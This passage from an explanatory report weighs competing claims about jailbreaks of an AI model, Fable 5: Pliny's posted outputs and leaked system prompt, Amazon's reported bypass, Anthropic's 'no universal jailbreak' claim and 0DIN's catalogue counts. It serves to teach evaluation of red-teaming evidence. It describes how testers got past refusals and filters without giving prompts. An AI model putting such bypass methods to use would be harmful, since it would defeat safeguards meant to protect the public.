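These reasons weakened with time. Once Anthropic had installed its new filter, a description of the old jailbreak would have been much less useful to attackers, and Kessler could have released a summary of the evaluation he mentioned. Secrecy also limited scrutiny within the government. Kessler confirmed that the order hadn't gone through the multi-department review that export licence applications get, and said the rules didn't require it.

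All three parties had interests that a reader should consider. The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to call the jailbreak minor. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, so its warning went against its financial interest. That suggests its concern was sincere, though it could still have overestimated the finding.

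CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for such cases. The two would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, rate the severity and authorise disclosure. This would have produced much better evidence than a round of phone calls. But the government would be checking evidence for its own decisions, so outsiders would have reason to trust the process only if the government published the results, including those that embarrassed officials.

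### The jailbreak that Pliny posted

Publishing more material doesn't necessarily settle a dispute either. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots and said the model had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

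Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It added that persuading a model to continue after a refusal doesn't disable the separate filters that guard against the most serious misuse.

Anthropic could be right about the first point even if Pliny faked nothing. When Fable 5's filters detect a sensitive request, the service passes it to the older Opus 4.8. A tester who missed the switch could mistakenly post an Opus answer as a Fable one. Anthropic can check which model answered in its logs, since it keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, but a reader with only a screenshot can't. The company could have helped by saying which answers it meant, for instance by numbering the screenshots.

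Readers could check the second point against a textbook if a screenshot showed enough of the answer. The leaked system prompt matters less than it may seem, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't regard revealing one as a security risk.

The two sides also defined "jailbreak" differently. Daily Security Review notes that developers typically reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass of all safety filters, while researchers often use it for any method that produces restricted output. Reporters can avoid taking sides by describing what the model wrote and what it was supposed to refuse.

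### When a developer reports finding nothing

Developers make claims about jailbreaks that are even harder to check. Anthropic said in its June statement that the US government, the UK institute AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. On 30 June it repeated that nobody had found one "at the time of writing".

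If a report says that testers found no universal jailbreak, an outsider can't confirm this by testing the model. Failing to find one proves little, and finding one would only show that the claim is now out of date. To check the claim properly, the outsider would need the testers' records, including their partial successes and their definition of "universal".

CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. This is compatible with Anthropic's "no universal jailbreak" statement if the jailbreak unblocked too few kinds of request to count as universal. A reader who saw only that statement might not realize that government testers had jailbroken the model so quickly.

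Large numbers of failed attempts can also be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. CNAS cites an Anthropic result from January 2026 in which testers found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. If the attempts were independent and equally good, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 66,000 (3/198,000) at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with an automated tool would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 66,000 tries.

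Real attempts vary, and a new method can make earlier failed attempts irrelevant. AISI developed a stronger automated attack in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. That result doesn't carry over to Anthropic's safeguards, but it shows how little time a skilled team may need. Anthropic itself says testers will probably find universal jailbreaks for its model eventually.

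A developer could make such claims easier to judge by publishing the number of testers, the hours each team spent, its definition of success and the best attack that fell short of it. It could also let AISI publish its own account of the search, which would give readers a description from an organization whose product wasn't at stake.

### Eleven jailbreaks on the first day

Independent testers' claims can be just as hard to check. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a tool for finding them, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of these jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall gives no prompts, answers or grading rules.

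He also doesn't give the size of the catalogue, which matters for a count as low as 11. Suppose it contains 1,000 jailbreaks and the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one 1% of the time. The judge would then report about ten successes even if none of the jailbreaks worked.

If the service passed some of 0DIN's requests to the older model, Opus 4.8, which is vulnerable to far more of the catalogue, 0DIN may also have counted Opus answers as Fable failures. The company may have checked for this, but Hall doesn't mention it.

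The apparent improvement from 130 to 11 is also uncertain, because Hall says the suspension cut the testing short and calls 11 a minimum. If 0DIN spent more time testing the two older models, the three numbers aren't comparable. Still, Hall credits Anthropic with real progress. A company selling a jailbreak scanner has little commercial reason to report that, so the general trend is fairly believable.

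Hall also blames the suspension on Pliny's viral post, but Anthropic and most news reports trace it to Amazon. The mistake is understandable, since he wrote four days after the order, which didn't identify the jailbreak. A reader who trusted him on this point would have judged the government's decision by the wrong evidence.

### Six questions to ask

A reader who can't see the prompt can still ask who reran it, who chose the checker, which version the tester used, what baseline the results were compared with, who graded the harm, and when more material will come out. The table applies these questions to the four claims about Fable 5.

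| Question | Amazon's report | Pliny's post | Anthropic's "no universal jailbreak" | 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reran it? | Anthropic tested the findings on other models; no outsider has published a rerun | Nobody publicly; Anthropic examined the posted examples | Several teams attacked the model, but outsiders can't review their records | Nobody publicly |
| Who chose the checker? | Anthropic chose Moussouris; the government relied on its own evaluation | Anthropic checked the claim itself | Anthropic worked with government and private testers | No known checker |
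| Which version? | Fable 5 before the new filter | Supposedly Fable 5 at launch; Anthropic disputes this for some answers | Fable 5 up to 30 June | Fable 5 at launch, with possible answers from Opus 4.8 |
| What baseline? | Weaker models, in Anthropic's own tests | Public sources, according to Anthropic | Safeguards on earlier models | Opus 4.7 and 4.8, perhaps with more testing time |
| Who graded the harm? | Anthropic and Moussouris called it minor; officials called it serious | Pliny and Anthropic, who disagree | The testers, by a definition that outsiders can't fully examine | 0DIN, by unstated rules |
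| When will more come out? | No date | No date | No date | No date, though 0DIN planned to test again |

The answers shouldn't count equally. If the dispute is about whether the model answered, the rerun and the version matter most. For Amazon's report, the baseline and the grading matter more, because Anthropic has admitted that the model answered. A missing release date has little bearing on whether a claim is true, but without one, readers shouldn't expect the evidence to improve.

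A reporter with time for only one call should ask for the fact that would change the story most. Amazon could say which public flaws it used, and 0DIN could give the size of its catalogue. Neither answer would help an attacker, so a refusal would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

### Wording that fits the evidence

Much of the confusion in June came from wording that went beyond the evidence. Readers could take "Amazon jailbroke Fable 5" to mean that the safeguards had broadly failed, and "experts found no jailbreak" to mean that several experts had looked. The wording below stays closer to what each kind of evidence supports.

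| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the tester's word | "0DIN says that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5" |
| Posted answers of disputed origin | "Pliny posted answers and attributed them to Fable 5, but Anthropic says another source produced some of them" |
| A review by someone one side chose | "An expert who read the report at Anthropic's invitation considers the finding harmless" |
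| An admission by the developer | "Anthropic accepts that Amazon got past a safeguard, but disputes that this was dangerous" |
| An independent rerun without expert grading, such as CERT/CC's test of ChatGPT | "An outside organisation reproduced the jailbreak", with no claim about how dangerous the answers were |
| An independent rerun, with experts comparing the answers with other tools | "The jailbreak gave attackers help that they couldn't easily get elsewhere", if that is what the experts found |
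| An unsuccessful search | "Testers had found no universal jailbreak by 30 June", with the hours they spent and their definition |

An official needs to choose verbs just as carefully and has a harder decision, because waiting for better evidence may be dangerous. If a trusted company reports a serious jailbreak, the official can reasonably ask for a short pause based on that report alone. A long suspension should require an independent rerun and a comparison with other models, which a capable team could begin on the first day of the pause. The official can say publicly that the pause is based on an unconfirmed report and give the date by which the government will confirm the finding or let the model return.
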